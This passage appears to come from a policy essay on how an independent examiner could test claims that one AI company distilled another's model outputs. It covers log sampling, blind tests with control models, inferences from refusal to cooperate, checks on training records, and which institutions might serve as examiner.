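The examiner can test whether the requests are real by comparing a random sample with records held by cloud platforms and payment companies. If Alder had invented 1% of the requests, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none of the fakes is

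$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

So the examiner would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake, and could expose it if the outside records were complete.

Next, under a confidentiality agreement, the examiner looks for links to Birch before reading Alder's conclusions. The examiner also applies the counting rule and considers whether a reseller could have produced the same pattern. Birch has to know enough about the evidence to answer the accusation. Alder might not want Birch to see the exact metadata, but the examiner could tell Birch that it led to two engineers between March and May. Birch might reply that one of them had left in February, and the examiner could verify that.

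Birch then gives the examiner, at a minimum, access to the disputed model, including its token probabilities, and to an earlier version for comparison. Birch's training data would be much more useful. The examiner could use a computer that neither company controls to search it for the answers in Alder's sealed logs, so that neither company sees the other's data. Thousands of long, exact matches that never appeared on the web would be better evidence of training than any statistical test. Birch's records might also show where the answers came from, which matters if it bought them from a data vendor.

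If Birch provides only the model, the examiner has to rely on tests of its outputs. Whoever runs them should not know which model is which. Suppose the examiner gives a tester outputs from 24 models, labelled only with letters:

- Birch's disputed model
- 19 comparison models whose developers can show that they didn't use Alder's answers
- four models that the examiner deliberately trained on Alder's answers

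If the tester fails to detect the last four, a negative result for Birch means very little. If Birch's model is clean and otherwise similar to the 19 clean ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Lowering that to 1 in 100 would take 99 clean models, which would be very hard to find. This kind of blind test can therefore support an accusation but shouldn't decide it alone. The outputs could also reveal which model is Birch's, for instance by including its name, so the tester should score them with a fixed program.

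The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses controls in much the same way. In 2018, after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, it sent samples from the case to outside laboratories along with control samples it had prepared. It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found another substance, BZ. The OPCW had to explain that it had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample. An examiner could avoid a similar argument by sealing the list of control models before the tests and publishing it with the results.

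Finally, the examiner publishes a separate finding for each of the five claims. The examiner might find it almost certain that someone made the requests, very likely that Birch controlled the accounts, and likely that Birch trained on some of the answers, but be unable to determine how much the answers helped. To measure that, Birch could train two smaller models, one with the answers and one without, but the result might not hold for the full-sized model. An examiner who has seen only company records should usually say "not examined" about the Chinese government's role, because "no evidence" would suggest that someone had looked.

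### If Birch refuses or its records are false

If Birch refuses to take part, the examiner can still check Alder's logs and test the public version of Birch's model. It is harder to decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence, because innocent companies also have reasons to refuse. They may want to protect trade secrets or need official permission to let data leave China. Training records also show which chips a company used, so a company that had broken export controls might refuse even if it had never distilled anything.

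Suppose that 90% of guilty companies would refuse, but so would 70% of innocent ones. If the examiner thought there was a 50% chance that Birch was guilty, its refusal would raise that to only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56.$$

If the procedure protected trade secrets, left export controls out of its scope and had Beijing's approval, perhaps only 20% of innocent companies would refuse. The same refusal would then raise the probability of guilt to about 82%. Refusal is therefore more informative when innocent companies can safely accept the procedure. Arbitrators can already reason similarly under the International Bar Association's rules on evidence. If a party withholds a document without a satisfactory explanation, they may infer that the document would have harmed that party's interests.

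The same should apply to Alder. If it won't let the examiner see the metadata that supposedly leads to Birch, the examiner should report that nobody outside Alder has tested that link.

Birch might also cooperate but provide false records, such as a training dataset with Alder's answers removed. The examiner could ask for copies of the model that Birch saved at two points during training, then rerun the training between those points using the data Birch supplied. If the result is clearly different from the second copy, the records are incomplete. The examiner should also check that the final copy matches the weights Birch released publicly, because Birch could otherwise submit honest records for a different model.

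Rerunning even part of the training would be expensive for a model as large as Kimi K3, and small differences between computers could hide the removal of a few examples. The check also wouldn't detect false labels. If Birch had rewritten Alder's answers and recorded them as the work of its own staff, rerunning the training would still produce matching weights. The examiner would need other evidence, such as planted markers that survived the rewriting, invoices, or interviews with the people who supposedly wrote the examples.

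### Who could act as the examiner?

No existing candidate combines access to both companies' records with technical skill and independence.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Good in their own countries, uncertain elsewhere | High | They belong to governments, and some of those governments are accusers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Good for members' logs, none for Chinese companies' records | High | Low, because its members include accusers |
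| Universities | Whatever both companies allow | High, but often short of computing power | Fairly high if they disclose their funding |
| Arbitrators | Whatever both companies agree to, or a contract requires | Legal, so they would need technical experts | High if both sides help choose them |
| US–China dialogue | Could help to get official permission | Mainly diplomatic | Low, because it consists of the two governments |

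National AI institutes test advanced models for their governments, and the American and British ones have already evaluated K3. The American institute would be a poor choice of judge because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. A Chinese company would more easily accept an institute from a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants countries with such institutes to develop technical verification methods together. It is concerned with the automation of AI research, but some of the same methods could help to check training records.

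The Frontier Model Forum could usefully help its members compare logs, but no accused company would accept it as a judge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and three of the four have complained publicly about distillation. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has the same date as Anthropic's February report, though it does acknowledge that people can use the suspicious methods for benign reasons, which makes detection difficult. Chinese observers already see the American campaign against distillation as self-interested. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the April memorandum as an effort to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests.

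University researchers have developed many of the tests an examiner would use, but some of them depend on AI companies for money or access to models. Chinese and Western experts have worked together on attribution before. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) warned that the two countries' different understandings of attribution were increasingly harming relations. The study of international law by Chen and colleagues had five partner organisations, including the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. But these groups were discussing general rules, and it would be much harder for a Chinese expert to sign a finding that a leading Chinese company had lied.

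Arbitrators are used to disputes in which each side distrusts the other, and they can appoint technical experts. Their decisions are easier to enforce in China than an American court's, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty on recognising arbitration awards. But arbitration requires both companies' consent. If Birch is innocent, it may never have agreed to Alder's terms, and if it is guilty, it probably agreed under someone else's name, so the two companies would need a new agreement to arbitrate.

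The US–China dialogue is the least suitable candidate to examine evidence, though it might help someone else do so. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, though it wasn't clear what would count as one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave a similar account, and neither report mentions distillation. By November, the plans included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments could use the dialogue to let an examiner see training records without breaking Chinese law, and to agree that nobody would use those records to enforce export controls.

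The most promising arrangement would combine several of these candidates. Alder and Birch would each choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third to lead the panel. A university team would run the tests on secure computers at a third country's AI institute. Birch would have a stronger reason to take part if the US government promised to delay sanctions while Birch cooperated. The delay would have a deadline so that Birch couldn't use the examination to stall.

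Neither government seems likely to agree to all this soon. But half of the examination needs no permission from Beijing or the accused company. Anthropic could seal its logs now and let a university team inspect the metadata that allegedly matches Moonshot's senior staff. The team could report how strong the match was without publishing personal details.
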